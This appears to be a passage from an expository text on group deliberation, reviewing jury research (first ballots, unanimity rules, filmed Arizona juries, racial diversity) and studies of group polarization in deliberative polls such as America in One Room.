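*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the model on groups of three and six people who received private signals. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own signal pointed to innocence, roughly as the model predicts. But groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule, which the model does not predict.

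Small departures from the equilibrium can explain much of this gap. For six jurors with 70% accurate signals, the model predicts that jurors with an "innocent" signal vote guilty 65% of the time (*s*) and that the rate of wrongful convictions is 19%. If they voted guilty 50% of the time instead, the rate would fall to 8%, because a single vote for innocence is enough to acquit.

Some of the groups held a straw poll before the binding vote, which is a very limited form of deliberation. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv allowed freer communication in an experiment published in 2011. They compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. The rules led to clearly different results when members could not communicate. Communication reduced those differences and improved the groups' decisions under every rule. Participants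 mostly shared their private information truthfully.

This is good evidence against applying the original model to groups that can talk. But a subject in such an experiment has only one simple signal to report, whereas the students choosing a president each had to remember dozens of facts. So jurors who aren't trying to hide anything may still fail to mention a fact that would have changed the verdict.

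### Checking agreement against private ballots

A *false consensus* is an agreement that a group declares but some members don't privately share. To detect one, researchers need a private ballot on the same question the group answered in public.

Suppose a panel of 12 votes privately on whether to allow a genetically modified crop and splits seven to five in favour. After two days, the chair reads out a recommendation to allow it and nobody objects. A second private ballot then splits eight to four. All five opponents appeared to have been persuaded when the recommendation was read out, but the number opposed in private had fallen by only one. If the ballot papers were numbered, researchers could also see which members had changed their votes.

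A member who still opposes the crop may sincerely accept the report as a fair statement of what the panel decided, so a gap between public and private answers is not always a sign of pressure. The ballot should therefore ask separately which option she thinks best and whether she can accept the report. Organisers also need to guarantee that nobody can trace the answers, which is difficult on a small panel where everyone can guess who cast the one vote against. Secrecy does not remove loyalty to the group, either. Some members of British Columbia's assembly may have backed its recommendation in a secret ballot for the sake of unity.

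A match between public and private answers does not rule out pressure to agree, because pressure can also change what people believe. Some of Asch's subjects decided that the majority must be right, so their private answers would have matched their public ones. In the groups where each member's information favoured candidate B, 71% of groups chose B, and 75% of members privately preferred B afterwards. There is little sign that these members were hiding disagreement. They had sincerely reached a conclusion that the group's combined information did not support.

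### Whether to require unanimity

Under a unanimity rule, a majority has to answer its opponents, which may be why the rule brought outnumbered women closer to an equal share of the talking in the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues. Asch found that one dissenter made others much more independent, even when the dissenter was wrong, so a rule that gives the first objector a reason to speak may also encourage a second.

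But requiring unanimity also makes the last dissenter the only obstacle to finishing, which gives the others a reason to wear her down. Under majority rule they don't have much reason to, because they can decide without her. *Judging the jury vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity apparently "doesn’t promote discussion as well as some people have thought". The rule also isn't neutral between the options. If a panel must agree unanimously before it recommends closing a landfill site, one member who wants to keep it open can defeat the other 11.

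Unanimity seems more useful as an aim during the discussion than as a condition for ending it. A moderator can keep asking what would satisfy the remaining objectors without requiring them to give in. The panel can then vote by secret ballot and publish the vote count and the minority's reasons. This procedure fits Cohen's account, in which participants seek consensus but may end with a vote.

Habermas's test sets a higher standard, since everyone affected has to be able to accept the norm, but it doesn't follow that a forum should require unanimity. If a panel can't go home until all 12 members agree, some may agree only because they are tired. A unanimous private vote would be better evidence of a shared conviction if only seven votes had been needed.

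## What jury research shows

Jurors are ordinary people who discuss a case in private and must reach a decision with real consequences. Bornstein and Greene, in *Jury Decision Making*, call juries "a real-world laboratory" for studying reasoning, persuasion and group behaviour. Courts summon jurors instead of asking for volunteers, so who serves depends less on interest in the subject than it does in a citizens' assembly. However, courts excuse some people and lawyers can reject others.

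A jury has a narrower task than a policy forum, deliberates without a moderator, and usually gives no reasons for its verdict. Jurors hear the case from two opposing sides, which protects them from a one-sided briefing better than the arrangements of many assemblies do. The law also requires criminal jurors to acquit if they remain unsure, while assembly members who can't decide between two policies have no such rule.

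### First ballots and final verdicts

The classic study is *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. According to *The Hung Jury*, judges filled in questionnaires on 3,576 jury trials and gave the verdict they would have reached themselves. For 225 trials, Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors to reconstruct the first ballot.

| Votes for guilty on the first ballot | Trials | Jury convicted | Jury hung | Jury acquitted |
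|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 to 5 | 41 | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 to 11 | 105 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 12 | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first-ballot majority prevailed in about 91% of trials, excluding the ten in which the first ballot was tied. *Jury Research in America*, an early review, gives about 90% for this study and two others. But the 91% includes 69 juries that were unanimous on the first ballot. In the 146 that began with a majority but were not unanimous, the majority prevailed about 87% of the time. Most of the rest hung, and only about six adopted the minority's verdict.

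Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to the liquid that develops a photograph: "it brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined". This could mean that discussion hardly matters, or that the trial had already persuaded most jurors of the right verdict, so there was little for discussion to correct.

The 90% figure doesn't show which reading is right, because first majorities could usually prevail whether discussion was excellent or useless. Suppose each of 12 jurors independently has a 70% chance of favouring the correct verdict before any discussion. When there is no tie, the majority will be right about 96% of the time. Even discussion that always led to the correct verdict would then overturn only about 4% of first majorities.

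The first ballot is also a poor record of what jurors thought before deliberating. Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005), in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, point out that juries often talk at length before they vote. Any juror persuaded during that time appears in Kalven and Zeisel's figures as having held that opinion from the start.

### How verdicts shift

In 2000–2001, the National Center for State Courts surveyed jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Juries acquitted in 11 of the 89 trials where a strong majority favoured conviction on the first vote, and convicted in only 3 of the 71 where a strong majority favoured acquittal. *Hung Juries*, a summary by one of the researchers, compares the 11 acquittals to the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually wins over the rest.

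This difference fits earlier mock-jury research, in which jurors who argued for acquittal persuaded other jurors more easily than those who argued for conviction. The law gives jurors arguing for acquittal an advantage, since they need only raise a reasonable doubt. But the difference is based on 14 trials, and another study of actual juries did not find it.

Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed answers from 3,497 jurors in the same project. About 20% said they began leaning towards one side only during deliberation. In an earlier survey of Arizona civil jurors, 46% said they made up their minds during deliberation. Jurors may misremember when they decided, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that discussion merely reveals a settled outcome.

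Waters and Hans also asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". Over a third gave a different verdict from their jury's. Some of them had held out until the jury hung, but most juries reach a verdict, so many others must have gone along with a decision they would not have made alone. This may be false consensus on a large scale, or on a smaller one if some jurors took the question to mean what they thought before hearing the others, or what they would have done if free to ignore the judge's instructions.

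The first ballot therefore predicts most verdicts, but discussion sometimes reverses a large majority, and jurors report that it helps them decide. The private answers also show that a juror can change her vote without changing her mind.

### Starting with a vote or with the evidence

In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington had 69 mock juries judge the same criminal case. They randomly assigned each jury a rule requiring eight, ten or all 12 members to agree. Jurors could choose among four verdicts, which gave them more ways to change their minds than a choice between guilty and not guilty. In 13 of the juries (19%), the outcome differed from the initial majority's preference. Four of those juries hung, and the other nine reached a different verdict.

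The researchers distinguished two styles of discussion. *Verdict-driven* juries tended to hold a formal vote within the first ten minutes and kept voting until enough members agreed. *Evidence-driven* juries worked through what had happened before voting. Juries that did not need unanimity were more often verdict-driven. They finished sooner and discussed the evidence less thoroughly. Their members also rated the discussions as less thorough and their fellow jurors as less open-minded.

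An early vote may do harm by making people take sides before they have compared what they know. In the hidden-profile experiments, people judged new facts by whether they fitted an existing preference, and a public vote gives them a preference to defend. The jury experiment does not isolate the effect of early voting, because the researchers assigned the decision rule but not the style of discussion.

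The US Supreme Court debated these questions in 1972, when it allowed states to convict on split votes. In *Johnson v. Louisiana*, Justice White assumed that a majority would outvote the others only after discussion had stopped being useful. The dissenting justices feared that discussion would turn into "polite and academic conversation". Morris notes in *Racist Intent Reaps Racist Results* (2022) that the juries in the three trials behind the companion case, *Apodaca v. Oregon*, each took less than 51 minutes to gather, elect a foreman, deliberate and report a verdict. That left little time to exhaust reasoned discussion, although simple cases can be quick.

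### Fifty filmed juries

Much better evidence on this point comes from the Arizona Jury Project, which filmed the deliberations of 50 real civil juries between 1998 and 2001. Each jury had eight members, six of whom had to agree on a verdict. Diamond and colleagues report that 33 juries reached unanimous verdicts, 16 reached verdicts with at least one member dissenting on some claim, and one hung. Over 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but so many lawyers and litigants refused that the project included only 22% of eligible trials.

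The jurors generally argued seriously about the evidence and corrected one another's mistakes. Some majorities kept trying to persuade dissenters whose votes they didn't need, and one jury applauded when its dissenter finally agreed. Others stopped once they had six votes. One foreperson told a dissenter, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you". On another jury, two members began to sympathize with a lone juror's case for a modest award, but the others were already signing the verdict form. The judge in that trial would also have awarded damages.

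Outvoted jurors resembled the rest in age, education, sex and race, talked about as much, and gave reasons based on the evidence. In one case the lone dissenter was the only juror who had understood a legal instruction. The majority believed that a property owner was not liable for a dangerous condition if he thought it was safe. Once they had enough votes, they stopped discussing the instruction and never asked the judge about it.

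After the trials, jurors rated their deliberations from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Outvoted jurors | Majority jurors on split juries | Jurors on unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own influence | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Other jurors' open-mindedness | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly the jury considered everyone's views | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Even the winners on split juries thought their discussions less thorough than jurors on unanimous juries did, so losing can't be the only reason for dissatisfaction on split juries. Outvoted jurors, winners and jurors on unanimous juries rated their cases as about equally close and the evidence as about equally easy. Because all 50 juries worked under the same rule, we can't conclude from the ratings that requiring unanimity would have improved the discussions. But the same pattern appeared in Hastie's experiment, which used random assignment, and that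 makes such an improvement more likely.

Even some of the unanimous verdicts were unanimous only in form. A unanimous verdict needed only the foreperson's signature, and one foreperson signed although she disagreed, saying that the others needed only six votes anyway. In six of the 14 split cases where a comparison was possible, the judge would have sided with the outvoted jurors.

### Split verdicts since Ramos

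A Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two, and he was sentenced to life without parole, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Ramos v. Louisiana*. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled in his case that the Constitution requires states to have unanimous juries for serious crimes. FindLaw reports that the ruling did not apply to convictions that were already final. Oregon still invalidated nearly 500 such convictions, while Louisiana left more than 1,000 people in prison.

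Povilonis (2026) counts 49 states that now require unanimity to acquit as well as to convict. Oregon is apparently the only state that still allows acquittal on a split vote. The ruling does not cover civil juries like those in Arizona.

Some of the concern about split verdicts was about race. An investigation by *The Advocate*, a Louisiana newspaper, found that Black defendants were 30% more likely than others to be convicted on a split vote, according to the New Jersey State Bar Foundation. Majorities may have ignored Black jurors, but prosecutors may also have brought weaker or more disputed cases against Black defendants. Comparing recorded deliberations from before and after 2020 could help separate these explanations, but courts rarely allow recording. *The curious case of the jury-shaped hole* argues that the objections to studying live juries are unconvincing, and that mock juries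 may be too unlike real ones to replace them in research.

### Mixed juries and status

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) tested whether a jury's racial make-up changes how its members reason. He showed 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan a 30-minute video summary of a Black man's trial for sexual assault. Fourteen juries were all white, and 15 had four white members and two Black members. Most participants were people on jury duty at a county courthouse.

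| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of deliberation | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |

The mixed juries may have covered more facts simply because they talked for longer, but that can't explain why they made fewer errors, since more talk gives people more chances to be wrong. The improvement didn't come mainly from what Black jurors contributed. White jurors on mixed juries raised more new facts than white jurors on all-white ones (5.3 each compared with 4.3) and made fewer mistakes. Someone mentioned racism in five all-white juries and nine mixed ones. Another juror objected to discussing it in all five of the all-white juries, but in only two of the mixed ones.

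Part of the effect appeared in private votes before deliberation, when 51% of white jurors on all-white juries favoured conviction, compared with 34% of white jurors on mixed juries and 23% of Black jurors. Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors made white jurors more careful to avoid prejudice, though he did not test this directly. If he is right, inclusion improves a forum in a way that a briefing or an advocate for absent people could not easily reproduce.

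The experiment can't show whether mixed juries reached better verdicts, because only one jury convicted and 12 had not agreed on a verdict after an hour. It also used a single trial, with a Black defendant, and the coders who counted facts and errors could see who was on each jury. *Police talk in the jury room* (Lynch and Laguna, 2024) has since examined how racially diverse groups discuss police evidence and develop reasonable doubt that takes race into account.

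*Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* found that in Washington drug cases with minority defendants, Black jurors were less likely than white jurors to vote to convict on the first ballot, but not on the final one. Jurors who changed their votes may have been persuaded by good arguments or given in to pressure, and vote counts don't show which.

In the 1950s, the sociologist Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues found that men and people in higher-status jobs talked more in mock juries and were more likely to become foreman. Later studies of a criminal case had mixed results on whether men talked more. In Sommers's juries, Black members became foreperson exactly in proportion to their numbers. Women made up 61% of the jurors and 48% of the forepersons, but with so few juries, the gap could be due to chance.

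### When discussion raises the award

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied how juries set the amount of punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. They used more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service, and recorded each person's judgment before discussion. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier judgments.

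In an invented example, six jurors privately favour $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $400,000, $500,000 and $1 million. The median is $300,000, but if the jurors averaged their figures they would award $375,000, because the $1 million figure pulls the average up. Some of the increase could therefore occur without anyone being persuaded. But in 27% of the actual juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand, which averaging can't normally produce.

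Schkade and colleagues attribute the upward shift in awards to a "rhetorical asymmetry": arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants to send a large company a message can always ask for more, while one who wants to reduce the award may seem to be excusing the company. Discussion also made the awards more erratic. When juries instead rated the severity of punishment on a scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is a form of group polarization. The upward shift therefore depended partly on whether juries expressed their judgment as a sum of money or as a rating.

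### What carries over to choosing norms

The findings about how jurors treat one another probably apply beyond the courtroom. A panel advising on whether hospitals should give younger patients priority for organs, for example, can also vote too early, stop listening once it has enough votes, or discuss the facts less carefully because everyone has the same background. Its organisers could delay the first open vote and keep a dissenter's objection on the agenda after the majority has enough votes. If the panel has to set a fine or compensation, the organisers could ask members to rate severity before naming a sum, and give them comparable amounts for reference.

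The reassuring explanation for the success of first majorities is harder to apply to a panel on organ priority. It assumes that jurors have a better than even chance of being right about what happened, and that their mistakes are largely independent. Members of the panel may instead share an interest or a moral blind spot. If nobody on the panel is over 70, a large first majority in favour of younger patients may reflect the panel's membership more than the merits, and discussion that merely preserves the majority will not correct this.

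Jury researchers also lack a reliable standard of correctness. Diamond and colleagues warn that when a judge and a jury disagree, nobody can usually tell which was right, and that both may be wrong when they agree. Still, the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a DNA test occasionally settles the question years later. No such test could show that a panel had chosen the wrong rule for allocating organs. Researchers could check whether the rule saved as many lives as the panel expected, but they would still have to decide how much an extra year of life for a young patient should count against one for an old patient.

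## How opinions change, and whether groups polarize

In *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to move the members of a group towards a more extreme point in the direction they already leaned. He calls this *group polarization*, and in a 2002 article he described it as a law. If he is right, a panel that is choosing a norm could go wrong without anyone noticing.

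The name "group polarization" is misleading, as Sunstein admits, because the group doesn't split into two camps. Suppose five neighbours rate a proposed rent cap from −5 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for), and start at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, an average of 1.8. If they conformed to one another, they would all end up near 1.8. If they polarized, they might end up at 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, with views that are more extreme but also closer together.

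Psychologists first noticed the pattern in the 1960s, when groups of male management students discussed how much risk was acceptable in various situations. Twelve of the 13 groups made riskier decisions than their members had favoured beforehand, and the members' private opinions shifted too. Groups became more cautious on other questions, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on the members' initial opinions, and groups that started further from the middle shifted more.

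### Two mechanisms

Sunstein's first explanation is a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose each of six neighbours knows three arguments for the rent cap and one against. Some of these overlap, so together they know 12 for and three against. By the end of the evening, each has heard nine more arguments for the cap than against it, up from two at the start. Even someone who weighs every argument fairly may come to support the cap more strongly. The wider debate may include just as many arguments against the cap, but the group knows only three of them.

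The second explanation is comparison with others. People want to appear, to themselves and to the group, to hold the kind of view the group admires. A manager who thinks of himself as bold may discover that his colleagues are just as bold, and take a bolder position to stay ahead. In one experiment, people who only learned what the others thought shifted about half as far as they did with discussion. Sunstein points out that this doesn't prove they cared about their image, because they may have treated the others' opinions as evidence. He also suggests that people state their views cautiously until they find that others agree, but he knew of no direct test of this.

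The two mechanisms violate different conditions of ideal deliberation. Comparison with others changes opinions without giving anyone a reason. A one-sided pool lacks balanced information, though members may still respond to reasons just as they should. A better briefing could correct the imbalance but would do little about the effect of comparison.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In the best-known test with political questions, held in Colorado in 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie put 63 people into ten groups, most with six members (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). The groups from Boulder, a mainly liberal city, and those from Colorado Springs, a mainly conservative one, discussed the same three issues: a treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. People gave their views anonymously before the discussion, then tried to reach a decision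 as a group (Sunstein, Oxford University Press blog). Afterwards, they gave their views anonymously again.

The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. In the working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the gap between the two cities grew significantly, while differences of opinion within the groups shrank. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie's *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) reports that the anonymous answers also became more extreme and more alike, so the shift was not just a show of unity in front of the others.

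If ideal deliberation would lead everyone to the same answer on civil unions, the two cities can't both have moved towards it, since they moved in opposite directions. But each could have moved towards what its own members would think after full consideration, if liberals and conservatives disagree more deeply than they first realised. The experiment can't show whether this happened. It also doesn't show how mixed groups behave, because the researchers put like-minded people together.

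### Homogenization, polarization and domination

Luskin and colleagues looked for such shifts in 21 deliberative polls, whose organisers assign people to small groups at random. They put each policy attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three measures for each group on each issue. In the formulas, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the group's average attitudes before and after deliberation, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the corresponding standard deviations, which measure how spread out the attitudes are.

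- Homogenization = *s*₁ − *s*₂. It is positive if the members' attitudes become more alike.
- Polarization = *S*(*m*₂ − *m*₁), where *S* is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. It is positive if the average moves towards the nearer end of the scale.
- Domination = *R*(*m*₂ − *m*₁), where *R* is 1 if the group's socially advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below. It is positive if the group moves in the direction of their initial view.

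In an invented example, a group of three graduates and three non-graduates discusses a charge for driving into the city centre. The graduates count as the advantaged members.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Non-graduates | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Group average | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation | 0.163 | 0.096 |

Homogenization is 0.163 − 0.096, or about 0.07. The group started above neutral and moved up, so polarization is 0.05. The graduates' initial average was 0.5, below the group's, so *R* is −1 and domination is −0.05. The group became more uniform and more extreme, and moved away from its advantaged members' initial average, only because two graduates came to view the charge more favorably. They may have heard a good argument for it, so a positive polarization score doesn't show that anything went wrong.

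### Twenty-one polls

The 21 polls, five of them online, took place in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The 5,736 participants met in 372 small groups and discussed 139 issues between them. Each group discussed several issues, which gives 2,601 group-issue pairs.

| Measure | Share of pairs with a positive score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
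| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination, by sex, education, income or all three | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

These averages are tiny. In a group of 20 with a typical spread of opinion, if just two members at opposite ends each move 0.1 towards the middle, homogenization reaches 0.015. On average, the groups moved slightly away from the extremes, contrary to Sunstein's law. They moved away from their advantaged members a little more often than towards them.

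The domination score can hide which side moved further. If the disadvantaged fifth of a group moves 0.4 towards the advantaged members, who move 0.2 towards them, domination is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, although the disadvantaged members moved twice as far. Luskin and colleagues reply that the effect on the group's overall opinion matters most for democracy, but they also report the two movements separately. In the polls, the two sides moved towards each other, and the advantaged members moved slightly further when the researchers considered sex, education or income alone.

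### What the averages can prove

Luskin and colleagues also conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the policies. They argue that social pressure would make all three scores clearly positive, whereas weighing the merits should make each score positive about half the time.

The second expectation depends on what shaped opinions before the poll. One-sided news about immigration, for example, may have pushed people further apart than full consideration would, so good deliberation should bring them towards the middle. But many people may answer near neutral on pension rules because they have never thought about them, so good deliberation should move them away from the middle. If the two kinds of influence are equally strong, good deliberation will polarize groups about half the time.

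But nobody has measured whether the two influences are equally strong. If one-sided influences had distorted opinion on 80% of the issues, good deliberation should have polarized groups only about 20% of the time, and 45% would be a bad result. Luskin and colleagues assumed an even balance because they saw no strong reason to think either influence was much stronger. They also interpreted the small departures from 50% as corrections of distortions in the outside world. That could be true, but the same reasoning could explain departures in the other direction.

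A slanted briefing could also pass this test. If it pushed every group towards building a new airport, it would polarize the groups that already favoured the airport and moderate those that opposed it. With equal numbers of each, half the groups would polarize and the average score would be near zero.

James Fishkin and Robert Luskin, who co-wrote the study, developed deliberative polling and so have an interest in its success, but the data are public and others can check the calculations. The average participant's attitude changed by 0.203 on the 0-to-1 scale, and a whole sample's average changed by 0.092 in one direction or the other, so the scores did not stay near zero simply because participants kept their opinions. The scores were similar in online polls and outside the English-speaking democracies. The researchers say they need only assume that full-consideration attitudes exist, and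 they call their test a "rough diagnostic".

The results are strong evidence that deliberative polls don't routinely polarize groups. Sunstein had already conceded this in a footnote, and attributed the lack of polarization to the briefing materials. The results are much weaker evidence that participants ended up closer to the views they would hold after full consideration.

### Who changes places with whom

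The average or standard deviation of a group's opinions can stay the same while individuals change their minds a lot. *Beyond Polarization* therefore measures *opinion mixing*, or how much people's order on a scale changes. In an invented example, five people rate a policy from 0 to 10.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Imran | 2 | 5 |
| Joan | 4 | 2 |
| Kofi | 5 | 8 |
| Lena | 6 | 4 |
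| Marek | 8 | 6 |

The same five ratings appear in both columns, so neither the average nor the spread has changed. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, is based on whether each pair of people is still in the same order. Six of the ten pairs are, and four have swapped: Imran with Joan, Imran with Lena, Kofi with Lena, and Kofi with Marek. So τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. If all five people had moved up by one point, or halved their distance from the average, no pair would have swapped and τ would be 1.

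The researchers calculated τ for two large online polls run with Meta. Control groups answered the same two surveys but had no briefing or discussion.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| People in the control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Median τ, deliberators | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median τ, control group | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which deliberators had the lower τ | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |
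| Questions on which deliberators' opinions became more spread out | 28 of 71 | 4 of 44 |

The pattern is very consistent, but the difference is small. About 65% of pairs kept their order among people who only answered the questions twice (τ = 0.296), compared with about 62% among those who deliberated (τ = 0.248), so deliberation made only two or three more pairs in every hundred swap places. Most of the reshuffling occurred even without deliberation, perhaps because few people had firm opinions on how to govern virtual worlds.

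The control groups' opinions also became less spread out on nearly every question, even without discussion. Some of the slight homogenization in the 21 polls may have the same cause, since Luskin and colleagues compared the polls' scores with zero instead of with a control group's.

The researchers regard reshuffling as a sign that people have reconsidered the question, and a parallel shift as more consistent with conformity. But conformity could also reshuffle people. The researchers calculated τ across the whole sample, so if each small group moved toward its own majority's view, and the majorities differed, people from different groups would change places in the overall ranking. Tired participants answering less carefully the second time would also lower τ.

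### What participants heard before they changed

To look for causes, the researchers used a third poll, held at 38 American colleges and universities in 2021, for which they could match transcripts to survey answers. A language model rated 6,232 statements that 617 participants made about eight proposals, such as a wealth tax. It scored each statement as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2), and also rated its justification and novelty.

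Groups whose average statement was one point more supportive of a proposal moved about 1.6 points further towards it on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, 28% of a group said nothing about a given proposal, and even their opinions moved about 1.2 points further for the same difference in statements. The link between statements and opinion change was stronger in groups that gave better justifications, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

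This could mean that good reasons persuade people, as the ideal requires. But anecdotes raise the justification score, even when they are only weakly connected to the proposal. The finding also fits Sunstein's first mechanism, in which people move towards whichever side they hear more arguments for. The briefing might also have persuaded people before they spoke, in which case their supportive statements would result from the change in opinion. Looking only at silent members reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they had read the briefing too.

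The grading adds some uncertainty. When four people judged 40 of the statements for support or opposition, all four agreed on only 15. The model was usually at least as close to the others' average as any one person was, but the researchers did not repeat this check for justification or novelty.

### Random seats at a budget meeting

Random seating gives better evidence of who influences whom. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, cites a study by Kevin Esterling, Archon Fung and Taeku Lee among the evidence that discussion rules, trained moderators and balanced information can reduce polarization. The three researchers analysed meetings on the US budget deficit that the organisation AmericaSpeaks held in 19 cities on one day in June 2010. Nearly 3,000 people took part, typically in groups of about ten, with balanced reading material and a moderator at each table. The organisers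 assigned seats at random, so some tables were more conservative than others by chance.

People became more conservative at more conservative tables and more liberal at more liberal ones. Conservatives did not respond more strongly than others to conservative company, nor did liberals to liberal company. The researchers concluded that there was no sign of Sunstein's law. Data from a 2007 meeting on health care in California gave similar results.

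But their test is stricter than Sunstein's definition, because they looked for an extra reaction among people who already agreed with their table. A table of conservatives could move to the right, as the Colorado Springs groups did, without that extra reaction. The experiment shows convincingly that people at a table affect one another's opinions, so a different seating draw would have produced different opinions.

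People at the same table also moved together on particular policies in ways their general ideology did not explain. Among those who found the discussion informative, liberals tended to become more supportive of spending cuts, and conservatives of higher taxes on the rich. These shifts look like open-mindedness, but they may also reflect the organisers' framing of the whole day around reducing the deficit, which both policies would do.

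### America in One Room

Partisan disagreement fell most strikingly at America in One Room, a deliberative poll that Fishkin and his colleagues held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters discussed 47 proposals, while a control group of 844 others only answered the surveys. Republicans and Democrats started out sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals, and by the end their average ratings had moved closer together on 22 of those.

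| Proposal, rated from 0 to 10 | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before they apply to live in the US | 7.90 → 5.32 | 3.30 → 2.44 | 4.60 → 2.88 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

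The control group's opinions hardly changed. Participants also rated the other party more warmly on a "feeling thermometer", by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. The change was largest among people who had started with the most extreme positions on many issues.

On these four proposals, both parties moved in the same direction, one further than the other, rather than meeting in the middle. On immigration, the Democrats became more extreme, which counts as polarization by Sunstein's definition, even though the gap between the parties narrowed. Some studies may disagree only because one measures the distance between two groups and another measures a single group's distance from neutral.

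When both parties move in the same direction, it suggests that they learned something from the same source. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that Fishkin explains the immigration result this way. He says many Republicans had believed that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might cause crime, and the discussions made clear that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. If he is right, the change was an improvement to the extent that the information was accurate and left out nothing important. Advisers with opposing views had checked the briefing. Fishkin and his colleagues also cite earlier polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little, which suggests that the discussion mattered too.

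### Why studies disagree

In a 2023 review of 80 papers, Caluwaerts and colleagues found a roughly even split between those that reported more polarization after deliberation and those that reported less, according to *Beyond Polarization*. This count gives small experiments as much weight as large ones and combines different definitions of polarization. Still, the split makes it unlikely that discussion has the same effect everywhere. Four features of a forum probably explain much of the difference in results.

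Group composition is the most obvious factor. In Colorado, everyone in a group leaned the same way, so the arguments they heard were likely to be one-sided. Groups drawn at random from a random sample usually include people who know the other side's arguments. But a mixed sample can still lack the people who matter most for an issue. Lindell describes a Finnish forum on immigration where opinions polarized in an anti-immigrant direction. The researchers thought this was partly because few immigrants were present. America in One Room had no undocumented immigrants, since only registered voters could take part, yet opinion there became more sympathetic to them. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, which may have partly made up for their absence.

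Information can supply arguments that nobody in the group would have thought of, and a moderator can make sure the group discusses them. Moderators at deliberative polls try to cover the briefing's arguments for each side. This should weaken Sunstein's first mechanism even in a group that leans one way.

The decision task affects the second mechanism. Members of a group that must reach a decision have a reason to find out early which side is winning and join it. Deliberative polls discourage even a show of hands, so participants have fewer chances to compare positions. The form of the answer matters too, as the mock juries' rising damage awards showed. But a decision task can't fully explain the Colorado results, because private opinions there also became more extreme.

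These explanations are plausible, but deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in several of these features, so comparing the two can't show which matters most. Luskin and colleagues accept this and suggest varying the features one at a time. An experiment could give like-minded groups a balanced briefing and a moderator, and ask only half the groups for a joint decision.

Not every shift to an extreme is a failure. Lindell draws on the theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson, who value deliberation for clarifying what people disagree about. Lindell notes that people who come to understand their preferences better may become more extreme, more moderate or neither. Sunstein himself thinks like-minded groups can be useful, because people who would go unheard in mixed groups can develop their arguments there first. He wants them to hear opposing views afterwards, so that they don't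 keep reinforcing one another.

### How long changes last

Most of these studies measured opinions right after the discussion. Participants in the budget meetings filled in the second survey as their last activity of the day, and those in Dallas did so just before going home. Lindell reports signs of lasting effects on people's interest in politics, political engagement and policy attitudes, but does not say how large the effects are or how long they last.

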